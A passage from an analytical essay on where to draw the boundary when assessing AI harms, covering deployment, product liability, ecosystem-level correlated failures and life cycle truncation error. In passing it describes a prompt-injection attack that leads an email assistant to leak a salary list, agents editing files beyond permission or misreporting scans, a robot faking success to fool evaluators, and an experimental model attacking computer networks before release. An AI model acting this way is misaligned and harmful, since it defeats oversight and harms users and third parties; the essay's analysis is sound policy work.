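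The number of deployers is also growing quickly. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a survey in which 31.5 per cent of hospitals already used generative AI in their electronic records and another 24.7 per cent planned to within a year.

One reply is that much of the work needs no expertise in AI. For example, a practice manager can find out who reads the conversations on a Saturday. Another is that assessors could evaluate types of deployment instead of starting afresh with each one. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites research by Kopka and colleagues, who recommend that tools for helping patients judge how urgently they need care be evaluated by use case and user group. One assessment could then serve many similar clinics, and each would check only what differs locally.

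The duplication of effort is harder to excuse. Suppose that 100 clinics run the same chatbot, and that each clinic's check has a 5 per cent chance of catching the dosing fault. On average, five clinics find it, and the other 95 pay for a check and keep the fault. If the clinics report their findings to a shared register and their checks are independent, the chance that at least one of them catches the fault is

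1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

and one clinic's discovery can protect all 100. Real checks would not be independent, because clinics that use the same checklist will miss the same things. The clinics would also still have paid for 100 checks to find something that the developer might have found with one. Sharing makes the duplication useful, but it remains expensive.

Assessing each deployment puts the expense on the parties least able to bear it. If each clinic is responsible for its own deployment, a developer can sell the same model to thousands of clinics and leave each one to discover the model's faults. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem. They argue that developers, who profit from good uses, have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of harmful ones, but wrote in 2024 that the law had no tool to make developers do so.

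### Weights that people download and use in private

Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home has no staff, monitoring or complaints procedure. Nobody will assess that deployment, because nobody else knows it exists. Assessing each deployment can also miss harm that occurs during a developer's own testing, before any customer uses the model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a statement in Google's framework that small-scale or private deployments "may pose substantially less risk" than large or public ones. This is plausible for bad medical advice, where the harm grows with the number of patients, but much less so for a computer attack or a biological weapon, where a single user could do enormous damage.

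In reply, Narayanan and Kapoor propose defending the places where an attacker has to act. An email scanner can catch a phishing message whether a person, a commercial model or a downloaded model wrote it. They would also require anyone who hosts an open or closed model for others to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That rule would cover people who rent access to an open model, but not people who run one on their own machines.

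The reply is fairly convincing for fraud, since the scanners already exist and have improved over decades. Biology also has outside defences, such as biosecurity screening, but they are weaker if the model can help an attacker get past them. Somebody has to test the model to find out whether it can, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

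## The case for assessing the product

The patient in the clinic case opened a branded chatbot without choosing the language model behind it, and probably could not have named that model. People who draw the boundary at the product start from this fact. A product has a maker who decided how it should work, and advertising that an assessor can compare with its behaviour. It also falls under product liability law, which courts have long used to decide who pays when a product injures someone.

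One assessment of the product can also serve every clinic that buys the chatbot. Unlike a test of the model alone, it covers the firm's standing instructions and reference work, which may make the model's answers safer or more dangerous.

### Risks that come with tools, memory and interface

Three Microsoft employees, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026), make this argument in detail in *The Illusion of Evaluation*. They accept that a product may inherit a risk from its model, but deny that a safety conclusion drawn from testing the model automatically applies to the product.

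One of their examples is an assistant that can search a company's documents and send email. The danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. For instance, an incoming email might tell the assistant to find the salary list and forward it to an outside address. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the developer's tests found that the model obeyed such instructions in 2 per cent of attempts. In a product that lets the assistant email anyone, 1,000 hostile messages would lead to about 20 leaks. In a second product, the same model can email only colleagues. It would still obey about 20 times, but the salary list would never leave the company. A third product summarises each email before the model acts on it, which could raise or lower the 2 per cent rate, and nobody will know which until somebody tests that product.

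Other risks can't be found by testing the model alone. Palia and colleagues mention a security assistant that accurately summarises the scans it ran but never scanned some critical machines, and a coding agent that makes the requested change but also alters files it had no permission to change. Memory can also create risks. If the clinic's chatbot had a record from last year that a patient's kidneys were healthy, it might not ask about them again.

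Testing a product properly takes more work than reading its answers. When a customer-service agent reports that it has issued a refund, Palia and colleagues would want to check the accounts for whether the money moved, and the rules for whether the customer was entitled to it. A record of the agent's request to the payment system shows only that the agent made the request. Such checks often require a copy of the product's databases and a good knowledge of its rules, which outsiders rarely have.

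Palia and colleagues acknowledge that their case is a practitioners' argument, not an experiment. They chose their 12 product examples for variety rather than drawing them from a record of incidents. They show convincingly that a model's test results can fail to carry over to a product, but not how often this happens. If the results carried over nine times out of ten, testing the model would still be worth the effort.

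Palia and colleagues propose a written record that ties one version of a product to one claim and one decision. For the clinic's chatbot, the claim might be that the current version asks about kidney disease before it names a dose. The record would set out which tests support the claim, which patients the tests left out, and what the firm will do about the gap, such as sending every dosing question to a pharmacist. A new model or a change to the standing instructions would prompt a review. They admit that companies could fill in the record without thinking, and that nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions.

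### A defective part in a finished product

Product liability law already covers finished products that contain another company's faulty part. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends it to software, including AI systems and cloud software. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its presentation, its foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is for. A warning does not make a defective product safe, so a line at the bottom of the screen advising patients to consult a doctor would not be enough to protect the software firm.

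The directive defines a component as any item, tangible or not, integrated into or connected to a product. That definition seems to cover a language model inside a chatbot. The result in the clinic case then depends on where the defect came from.

If the model itself tends to give the usual adult dose with no question about kidneys, the patient can claim against both the software firm and the developer. Either can be made to pay the whole sum and may then try to recover some of it from the other under national law. If the model would have included the question, but the firm's instruction to be brief suppressed it, the developer can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product.

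An assessor can separate these possibilities by adding one part at a time. Suppose, as an invented example, that a question about kidneys comes up in 90 of 100 test conversations with the bare model, 40 with the standing instructions added, and 45 with the complete chatbot, which also has its reference work. The instructions would then be causing most of the problem. A good product assessment therefore includes a test of the bare model, though the firm may not be able to examine a rented model any further.

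The missing nurse does not change what the firm owes the patient, because under the European Union's directive a third party's act or omission does not reduce the liability of a defective product's maker. The patient might still sue the clinic for negligence under national law, and a clinic that put its own name on the chatbot could count as its manufacturer. But the directive deliberately excludes the deployment when determining how much the firm must pay, to ensure that an injured person can collect compensation.

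The rule is hard on small firms that build on large developers' models. Such a firm must compensate the patient in full even when the developer caused the defect, and then has to pursue the much richer developer for its share. The directive provides for contracts in which the product's maker gives up its right to recover that share, but only to protect small component makers. It has no similar protection for a small firm that buys a component from a large company.

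The directive also covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and some damage to property and data. Financial loss on its own, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not count. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that companies selling AI agents under their own brand will be liable for injuries but not, under this law, for a customer's lost money. Claims over bad advice might also be difficult, because the directive does not treat information as a product. The software firm could argue that a wrong dose is just wrong information, like an error in an e-book. The patient would answer that the defect lies in the software that produced it. This seems the better argument, but courts will have to decide.

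Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many are behind. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished, 12 states with drafts, and five with no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The new rules apply only to products that reach the market from 9 December. The 1985 directive still applies to chatbots already on sale, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether its definition of a product includes software.

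The Commission withdrew a separate European proposal on AI liability that would have gone further, and members of the European Parliament are now divided over whether to revive it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Green member arguing for treating AI like other goods: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative."

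### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

Lawyers in the United States are testing the product boundary in court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT is a defective product, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The privacy group EPIC reports that Florida also wants the court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance. On 14 October, eight more state attorneys general filed their own suits. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) analyse those suits and five private ones from the same week.

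The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling people, particularly parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. Testing the model could hardly lead to this charge, since it depends on what the company told users. If OpenAI had sold a model with the same faults but described it honestly, the states would have a much weaker case.

OpenAI makes both the model and the app, so the states can accuse it without separating the two. The table sorts their main allegations by where the fault would lie.

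| Allegation | Where the fault would lie |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI gave parents false assurances of safety | The product, in its marketing |
| It rated the app as suitable from age 12 or 13 | The product, in its age label |
| It collected children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks | The product, in its accounts and sign-up |
| Users can easily get round some guardrails | Either, since both the app and the model's training can supply guardrails |
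| ChatGPT flatters users and imitates human emotion, which builds dependence | Mostly the model, although the company decides how to present it |
| OpenAI released one model after another with too little safety testing | The model |
| OpenAI's agents committed computer crimes | The model and its test environment, in at least one case before any release |

In its reply, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI also mentions both the product and the model. It cites age-specific protections in the product, including parental controls and break reminders, and "age-appropriate model protections".

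These are allegations, and there is less independent evidence behind them than the number of suits suggests. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states share counsel and that their complaints contain long identical passages. Still, the sorting suggests why plaintiffs like the product boundary, which lets them combine a flattering model, a missing age check and a reassuring advertisement in one claim against one company. That would be harder in the clinic case, where the developer trained the model and the software firm wrote the advertisement.

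### Models that nobody has made into a finished product

Many developers sell access to a model through a programming interface, which other companies connect to their own software. The interface is a commercial product, with a name, a price and terms of use, but it has no fixed use. An assessor cannot ask whether it is safe for its intended users, because it might end up in a medical chatbot or a video game. An analyst doing a life cycle assessment would likewise have no functional unit. ChatGPT has a milder version of this problem, since people ask it about both tax and chest pain.

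The legal test of foreseeable use helps a little with general interfaces. A developer that publishes its model's scores on health questions, as OpenAI does, would find it hard to argue that medical use was unforeseeable. The assessor could then test the interface on a handful of likely uses and give buyers the results as information. But this comes close to assessing the model, and supporters of the product boundary should probably admit that. A general interface is a component, so the full product assessment has to wait until somebody builds a product with it.

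Freely downloadable weights are a harder case. The European Union's directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the software firm had built its chatbot on a model that volunteers gave away, the firm, not the volunteers, would be liable for the model's defects. A company that gives its weights away may still be liable, because the directive covers software supplied in the course of business even when it is free. It is also unclear whether a model counts as open-source software when its developer publishes the weights but restricts their use.

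Anyone who substantially modifies a product without its maker's involvement and then puts it on the market takes on a manufacturer's liability. This would probably cover a business that strips the safety training from an open model and sells the result, but it would not cover a person who modifies the model in the same way for private use, because there is no product on the market to assess. Assessing the product therefore misses private modification, as assessing the deployment does.

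### Grok on X

The product boundary ought to work best where one company controls every part of the product. xAI, which trained the Grok models, had owned the social network X since March 2025. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users replied to photographs of women, and sometimes children, by asking Grok to edit them into bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the edited pictures publicly, often directly beneath the originals.

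Testing the model could have shown that it would make such images, but the model had no information about who had consented. The product had more information, because X could identify the account that had posted the photograph and the account requesting the edit. The product also posted the image as a public reply, so the victim and her followers would see what one user had requested.

X's first remedy shows a weakness in assessing only one product. On 9 January, X limited the image replies to paying subscribers, but people could still make similar images without paying in the separate Grok app. An assessor who examined only the replies on X would have recorded an improvement and missed the Grok app. Less than a week later, X announced that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

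Regulators concentrated on the platform. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. Two weeks later, the European Commission began to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU. An investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law. Both regulators could start without first deciding whether the network or the app was at fault, which was much easier because the model, product and platform had the same owner.

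### Korzekwa's objection

In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023), Rick Korzekwa of the research group AI Impacts describes a pattern in which a company develops a system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. Korzekwa rejects this pattern for the most advanced systems, doubting its assumptions that the evaluation is reliable and that the serious harm comes after release.

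He illustrates the first point with a simulated robot that was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. An advanced AI with goals that conflict with its makers' interests would have a reason to behave well in tests. His second point is that an AI under development might gain access to other computers, or manipulate the people working on it, before there is any product to approve.

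A real case now supports the second point. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks and spent days attacking Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face had not bought the model, which had not been put on sale. Even if it had been, Hugging Face could not have claimed under the new European directive, because only natural persons can.

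One reply is that product regulation can begin before the product is finished. Medicines regulators supervise trials on people long before they approve a drug, and a regulator could treat a risky training run or test in a similar way. American officials are already extending consumer law in this direction. State attorneys general (2026) warned OpenAI, in a letter about Hugging Face, that it might have violated consumer-protection statutes, and Iowa's October suit has a separate count on the testing of autonomous agents. It is unclear whether the courts will accept this use of consumer law.

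The unreliability of tests is a weaker objection to liability than to approval. A court can award damages for a wrong dose even if no test predicted it, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to look for faults that standard tests don't cover. But this works only if the company can afford to pay and someone is left to sue, and neither is certain in the catastrophes that concern Korzekwa.

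Korzekwa thinks that rules modelled on product safety may well belong in a wider approach, but objects to relying on them alone. Palia and colleagues accept that one verified case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon can be enough to justify restricting access. Korzekwa's argument is strong for a model that might break out of a laboratory, but it doesn't excuse the software firm for selling a medical chatbot that it has not tested on a patient with weak kidneys.

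## The case for assessing the wider ecosystem

Every model, deployment and product in a market can pass its own assessment while people suffer a harm that none of those assessments would detect, because the harm exists only in the aggregate. Much of the case for assessing the wider ecosystem rests on harms of this kind. A small calculation shows that they are possible.

### Three employers and one model

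Suppose that three employers screen the same 1,000 qualified applicants, and that each wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three reject a given applicant is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or about one applicant in the 1,000. If all three use the same model with the same criteria, they can reject the same 100 people. An auditor who visits any one employer will find a 10 per cent error rate in either case.

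Employers may also use different models that share some of their mistakes. Suppose the three models always agree on a random 30 per cent of applicants and err independently on the rest. The chance that all three reject an applicant is then 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 0.031.

| Screening of 1,000 qualified applicants | Rejections each employer's audit finds | People whom at least one employer rejects | People whom all three reject |
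| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 100 | 271 | 1 |
| Partly shared mistakes | 100 | 220 | 31 |
| One shared model | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The employers make 300 wrong rejections in every row. Sharing a model reduces the number of people wrongly rejected at least once from 271 to 100, but every employer rejects those 100. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* that this is usually worse, because the difference between no offers and one matters much more than the difference between one and two. Life cycle assessment has no good way to handle this because it adds burdens up, and a third rejection can do more damage than a first. For the same reason, adding up the employers' audits will not reveal the harm.

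Second opinions have the same weakness. If the clinic's patient had checked the dose with another company's chatbot that ran on the same model, the chatbot could easily have repeated the mistake, and the patient might have taken the repetition as confirmation.

Some aggregate harms involve no mistakes. If developers halve the energy that a query uses and people then send three times as many queries, total consumption rises by half, although every per-query assessment shows an improvement. Increased use that offsets a gain in efficiency is called a rebound effect. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) count it among the harms that come mainly from AI's integration into the economy rather than from its direct use of resources. They note that Google's emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite gains in efficiency.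 This increase is consistent with a rebound effect but does not prove one, since demand might have grown anyway.

### Early work on shared failure

Research on the problem began with the employers' losses. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In farming, one disease can destroy a monoculture, but the harm they found requires no such shock. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool. A public algorithm is more accurate than either firm's private one, so each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does. But two independent rankings contain more information than one ranking used twice, so the two hires can be worse on average when both firms use the public algorithm.

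Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned to the applicants. They use "outcome homogenisation" for the tendency of the same people to get bad results from every decision-maker, and measure it as a ratio:

homogenisation = share of people whom every system fails ÷ share expected if the systems failed independently

A value of 1 means independence. In the three-employer example, one shared model gives 0.1 ÷ 0.001, or 100.

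The researchers expected shared components to raise the ratio. Sharing training data usually did, but sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. On one set of face photographs, classifiers trained from scratch failed the same people more often than classifiers built on a shared model. An assessor therefore has to measure shared failure rather than infer it from a list of suppliers.

Toups and colleagues measured how often competing commercial systems fail on the same inputs, using systems that recognised speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of text. On one set of spoken digits, the three companies' systems failed on 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent of recordings. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7 per cent of recordings, but they did so on 12.9 per cent. Improving one product did not necessarily reduce these shared failures. When Amazon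 improved its sentiment software, it fixed 78 errors that both competitors also made, but introduced 78 new ones that they also made.

In the same study, the failures of two dermatologists who examined photographs of skin lesions overlapped even more than those of two AI models. Fair criticism of AI models would compare them with the people they replace, whose failures may not be independent either.

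### How often different language models fail together

An employer that chooses a different language model from its competitors may only partly avoid the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

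Later studies found the same pattern in narrower subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but their majority vote scored only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors in rough numerical estimates. With errors that correlated, estimates from 30 models provide less information than two independent estimates would.

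The three-employer calculation depends on how often all the models fail together, and correlations between pairs can understate that. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 frontier models all failed the same 16 of 480 questions in one set and the same 6 of 200 in a harder one, or about 3 per cent of each. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 0.11 and 0.5 per cent, respectively. The counts are small, but even the lower ends of the confidence intervals, 1.9 and 1.1 per cent, are well above the predictions.

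Some of this agreement comes from flawed test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which compared 37 models, traced some nearly unanimous "errors" to such questions. They probably do not explain most of the agreement. In the study of numerical estimates, removing the suspect questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5 per cent.

A bigger uncertainty is how much the results depend on the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and the figure for Claude and Gemini was 0.74. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 other tasks and a different measure, found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90 with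 one another. Someone assessing medical chatbots would need to test them on medical questions, because agreement on forecasts is weak evidence of agreement on doses.

### Evidence from hiring

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models choose between pairs of invented job candidates. They varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, and counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the rival. The exclusion rate was 5.6 per cent with the base models and 17.3 per cent after post-training, the later training that makes a model useful as an assistant.

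Much of that rise may be justified, because the post-trained models gave more weight to skills and experience and so agreed more about who was better qualified. The post-trained models excluded 20.1 per cent of older candidates and 14.5 per cent of younger ones. That difference is harder to justify, because the candidates' qualifications did not change with the date.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest real case to that of the three employers. The researchers obtained about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened between 2018 and 2022 by one vendor, pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, the figure would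 have been about 3 per cent. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies without a common vendor. In that experiment, the rate of total rejection matched what independent decisions would produce.

Pymetrics used specialised classifiers, not language models. The two sets of jobs also differed in several ways, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of a shared vendor. To test whether the rejected applicants were unsuited to any job, the researchers had pymetrics rescore a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of them.

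### When someone else gets the job

Hiring is an awkward example of aggregate harm because an employer that rejects one applicant normally hires another, as Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. The three-employer calculation omits this because it covers only screening. Hedden and Raghavan add that regulators might find discrimination more easily in one shared algorithm than in the combined effects of many.

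A simulation by Kim and colleagues gives this objection some support. When 30 employers with one vacancy each all used the same model, the applicants who got jobs were happier with their employers than when the employers chose independently, because they had more offers to choose from. The remaining complaint is about who goes without a job. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues accepted that some applicants must, but objected to one hierarchy shutting the same people out of a whole sector. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm would do this for long, because a decent one would respond to new experience and qualifications.

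The objection is much weaker where people are not competing for something scarce. One patient receiving the correct dose does not prevent another from receiving it, so if every medical chatbot makes the same mistake, nobody gains what the harmed patients lose. The moral case for assessing the wider ecosystem is therefore stronger for advice than for hiring, although the best evidence of shared failure comes from hiring.

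### Cascades inside one product

Failures can also build up within a single product. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use the term "cascade" for the way components, often run by different parties, alter what the next component receives. They illustrate it with an imagined chatbot that offers employees mental-health support:

1. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed."
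2. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work.
3. An outside company's classifier judges that this is a mental-health crisis.
4. The verdict triggers a crisis plan, which goes to the server that hosts the chatbot.
5. An open-weight language model receives the plan and writes a reply suited to a crisis.

A moment of stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report. Each component may have worked as its maker intended. The classifier might have judged the sentence harmless without the added messages, and the language model's reply might have been excellent in a real crisis. Testing the parts separately could miss the problem, while testing the whole chatbot might reveal the false alarm but not its cause.

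Neumann and Singh look at both the components and the parties who control them. One component may add information, another may change the model's behaviour, and a third may block part of the answer, while no party sees the whole chain. AI agents make the chain harder to trace because they can choose their tools during a task, so it may differ between runs. The wrong dose could also be a cascade, if the instruction to be brief and the lack of weekend staff combined to cause the harm.

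A cascade can injure one person in one conversation, and a realistic test of the product involved could expose the injury. Aggregate harms are different, because no test of one employer's software could show that two other employers had rejected the same applicant. Cascades are therefore a good reason to trace the connections within a product, but they do not always require assessing the entire ecosystem. Neumann and Singh give no figures for how often cascades happen.

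### Making somebody responsible

The most obvious objection to assessing the ecosystem is that nobody is responsible for it as a whole. An employer can lower its own error rate, but it usually cannot find out whom its competitors reject and has little reason to pay to do so. Toups and colleagues want public policy to fill this gap, with monitoring of shared failures and a means of redress for the people affected. Bone and colleagues similarly propose that central regulators use standard audits to measure how closely different firms' biases match.

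Existing law does little to assess the wider ecosystem. In *Beyond Safe Models*, Terren (2025) complains that the EU's AI Act relies mainly on providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, and that providers look for technical faults and serious incidents. Terren uses "ecosystem" more narrowly, to mean the deploying institution and its surroundings, but the complaint applies even more strongly to harms that cross institutions.

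The causes are also hard to isolate. Models may fail together because they share data or because some cases are difficult. Toups and colleagues found that difficulty alone could explain their results only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times harder than average. They thought shared components probably contributed, but could not test this because the companies disclosed so little. Researchers can sometimes learn more from open models. Bone and colleagues compared successive training stages of one model family, Olmo, and traced its increased age bias to the stage in which the model learns from example answers. A regulator may not need the full explanation before acting. If every chatbot gets the same dosing question wrong, the regulator can require a pharmacist to answer that question while researchers look for the cause.

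A more serious objection is that an assessment of everything doesn't hold anyone to anything. Schön and colleagues propose mandatory assessments of systemic risk before a model's release, including a test that weighs social benefits against harms to the environment and to justice. For a model with no fixed use, that could mean predicting its effects on most of the economy. A company could answer in generalities, and nobody could show that it was wrong. The life cycle standard's ideal of tracing every flow back to nature has a similar problem, so analysts leave some flows out.

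Authorities can also assess a smaller ecosystem. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute recommends that policymakers start with a particular harm and map the technical and organisational parts that contribute to it. Deployers would assess their own uses of AI but would not have to assess systemic risks. The essay compares this with the response to Hurricane Katrina, in which the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system, although weakened public services had also contributed to the deaths.

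To check for wrong doses, a health authority could ask every patient-advice chatbot on sale the same few hundred dosing questions and record the answers in a grid, with a row for each question and a column for each chatbot. The column totals would give each product's error rate. The rows would also show which questions every chatbot got wrong, a danger that can't be seen from the separate totals. The authority would not need access to the models' weights or patients' records. It could require each firm to correct that answer or send the question to a pharmacist.

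The authority would have to keep the rows and columns separate, because a wide boundary can also hide harm. Across all the jobs in the pymetrics data, the software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants. The ratio of 0.9 is above the 0.8 that US regulators use as a warning threshold. But when the researchers tested positions separately, they found a significant disadvantage for Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of those they could test.

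Forcing clinics to use different models would be a riskier remedy. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, employers who used the latest models made better hires than those who picked models at random, even though the latest models' errors were more alike. A clinic that gave up the most accurate model for variety might protect patients from a shared mistake but expose them to more mistakes of its own.

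## How much harm does each boundary leave out?

Supporters of each boundary can name something that the others leave out, but an omission matters only if it is large. The clinic's unread weekend conversations, for example, would be a minor omission if they hardly ever led to harm. Life cycle assessment analysts have worked on a similar problem for decades. They have a formula for the truncation error and several estimates of its size, but they still disagree about whether the usual remedy makes the results better or worse.

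### Following the suppliers back

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dairy releases 100 grams of carbon dioxide for each litre of milk. Its suppliers release 50 grams in serving the dairy, their own suppliers release 25 grams, and so on, with each stage adding half as much as the one before. The total is

100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = 200 grams

An analyst who counts only the dairy misses half of this, and one who goes back one further stage misses a quarter. If each stage adds a fraction *a* of the burden of the stage before, and the analyst stops after *n* further stages, then

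share of the total missed = aⁿ⁺¹

This is because the stages left out form a copy of the whole chain, multiplied by *a* once for each stage counted. The formula works only if *a* is below 1. Otherwise the stages never shrink and the total has no limit.

| Further stages followed | Share missed if *a* = 0.12 | If *a* = 0.5 | If *a* = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12% | 50% | 80% |
| One | 1.4% | 25% | 64% |
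| Two | 0.2% | 12.5% | 51% |
| Three | 0.02% | 6.3% | 41% |

An assessment that stops once a stage adds very little can still leave out several times that stage's burden. If each stage adds *a* times the burden of the one before, the uncounted stages together add *a*/(1 − *a*) times the burden of the last stage counted. The uncounted burden is equal to that of the last counted stage when *a* is 0.5, and four times as large when *a* is 0.8.

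### Industries that buy from one another

Real suppliers do not form a single line. The dairy buys electricity, the power station buys steel, and the steelworks buys electricity. Input-output analysis deals with these loops by using tables of what each industry in a country buys from every other. Lenzen, in *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI*, gives the central equation:

M = Q(I − A)⁻¹

*A* is a square table that shows how much each industry buys from every other industry to produce one dollar's worth of output. *Q* lists the burdens that each industry causes directly per dollar of output, such as emissions. *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The result, *M*, gives the full burden per dollar of each industry's product, including the burdens from all its suppliers. To find the burden of a purchase, the analyst multiplies *M* by a list of what the buyer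 bought.

The connection with the dairy's chain becomes clear when the inverse is written as a sum:

(I − A)⁻¹ = I + A + A² + A³ + …

The first term covers an industry's own burden, *A* covers its suppliers, *A*² covers their suppliers, and so on. With only one industry, *A* would be a single number *a* and the sum would be 1/(1 − *a*). The inverse adds up all the stages, so the analyst doesn't have to decide where to stop.

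Lenzen used Australian data to estimate how much an ordinary assessment misses when the analyst stops tracing suppliers. With roughly 100 industries, there are about 100 possible direct suppliers and 10,000 chains of two suppliers. For electricity generation, the first 100 suppliers were enough for a reasonably complete result. For the other products, even 10,000 chains left the total less than 80 per cent complete, and such a detailed study could still have an error of 20 to 50 per cent. Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input-Output-based Life-Cycle Inventories*, similarly puts the truncation error of conventional assessments at up to around 50 per cent, depending on the product.

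This variation can make comparisons misleading. Lenzen points out that the same cut-off can leave one product's total much less complete than another's, so a comparison of a plastic bottle with a glass one may favour whichever has more of its burden far back in the supply chain. The comparison would still work if both assessments missed the same share. Developers who test their models to the same depth could similarly mislead buyers if one model's harms arise mostly in its answers and the other's mostly in how people use those answers.

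Suh, Lenzen and colleagues (2004), in *System boundary selection for life cycle inventories using hybrid approaches*, explain that analysts seldom notice the error from excluding processes because they often dismiss those processes as negligible without assessing them. Studies that used input-output tables found that the excluded processes could contribute as much as the included ones.

Most later estimates of the error are substantial, but they vary widely. Agez (2020) gives a typical published range of 20 to 50 per cent, and attributes an average underestimate of about 6 per cent to missing services such as insurance and accounting. In *Uncertainty Implications of Hybrid Approach in LCA* (2019), filling the gaps in one existing assessment raised its average greenhouse gas emissions by 38 per cent. When Agez (2021) filled the gaps throughout ecoinvent, a large database of industrial processes,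 the scores changed by amounts ranging from a few per cent to a factor of three.

These figures are uncertain because nobody has a complete record of the real economy to compare them with. Researchers usually construct a "complete" system from input-output tables and treat whatever an assessment leaves out of it as the error. In *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input-Output Analysis*, Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018) found that different methods could give significantly different estimates from the same tables, and that stricter rules about what an analyst may leave out reduced the error only a little. I think this evidence gives more support to the claim that truncation errors are often large than to any particular percentage.

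### When filling the gap makes the answer worse

The usual remedy is a *hybrid* assessment, which uses detailed data on individual processes where they exist and fills the gaps from input-output tables. The tables cover everything but are coarse, since a single row might combine dozens of different products. Yang, Heijungs and Brandão (2017), in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) does not necessarily yield more accurate results*, showed that filling the gaps this way can make an assessment less accurate than leaving them unfilled.

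Researchers invented an economy with five products: maize, wheat, energy, machines and popcorn. Because they had made up all the data, they knew that a kilogram of popcorn caused 3.55 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions. When they removed maize from the detailed data, the estimate fell to 2.36 kilograms, about a third too low. They then filled the gap from a coarse table that combined maize and wheat into "agriculture", and the estimate rose to 5.87 kilograms, 65 per cent too high.

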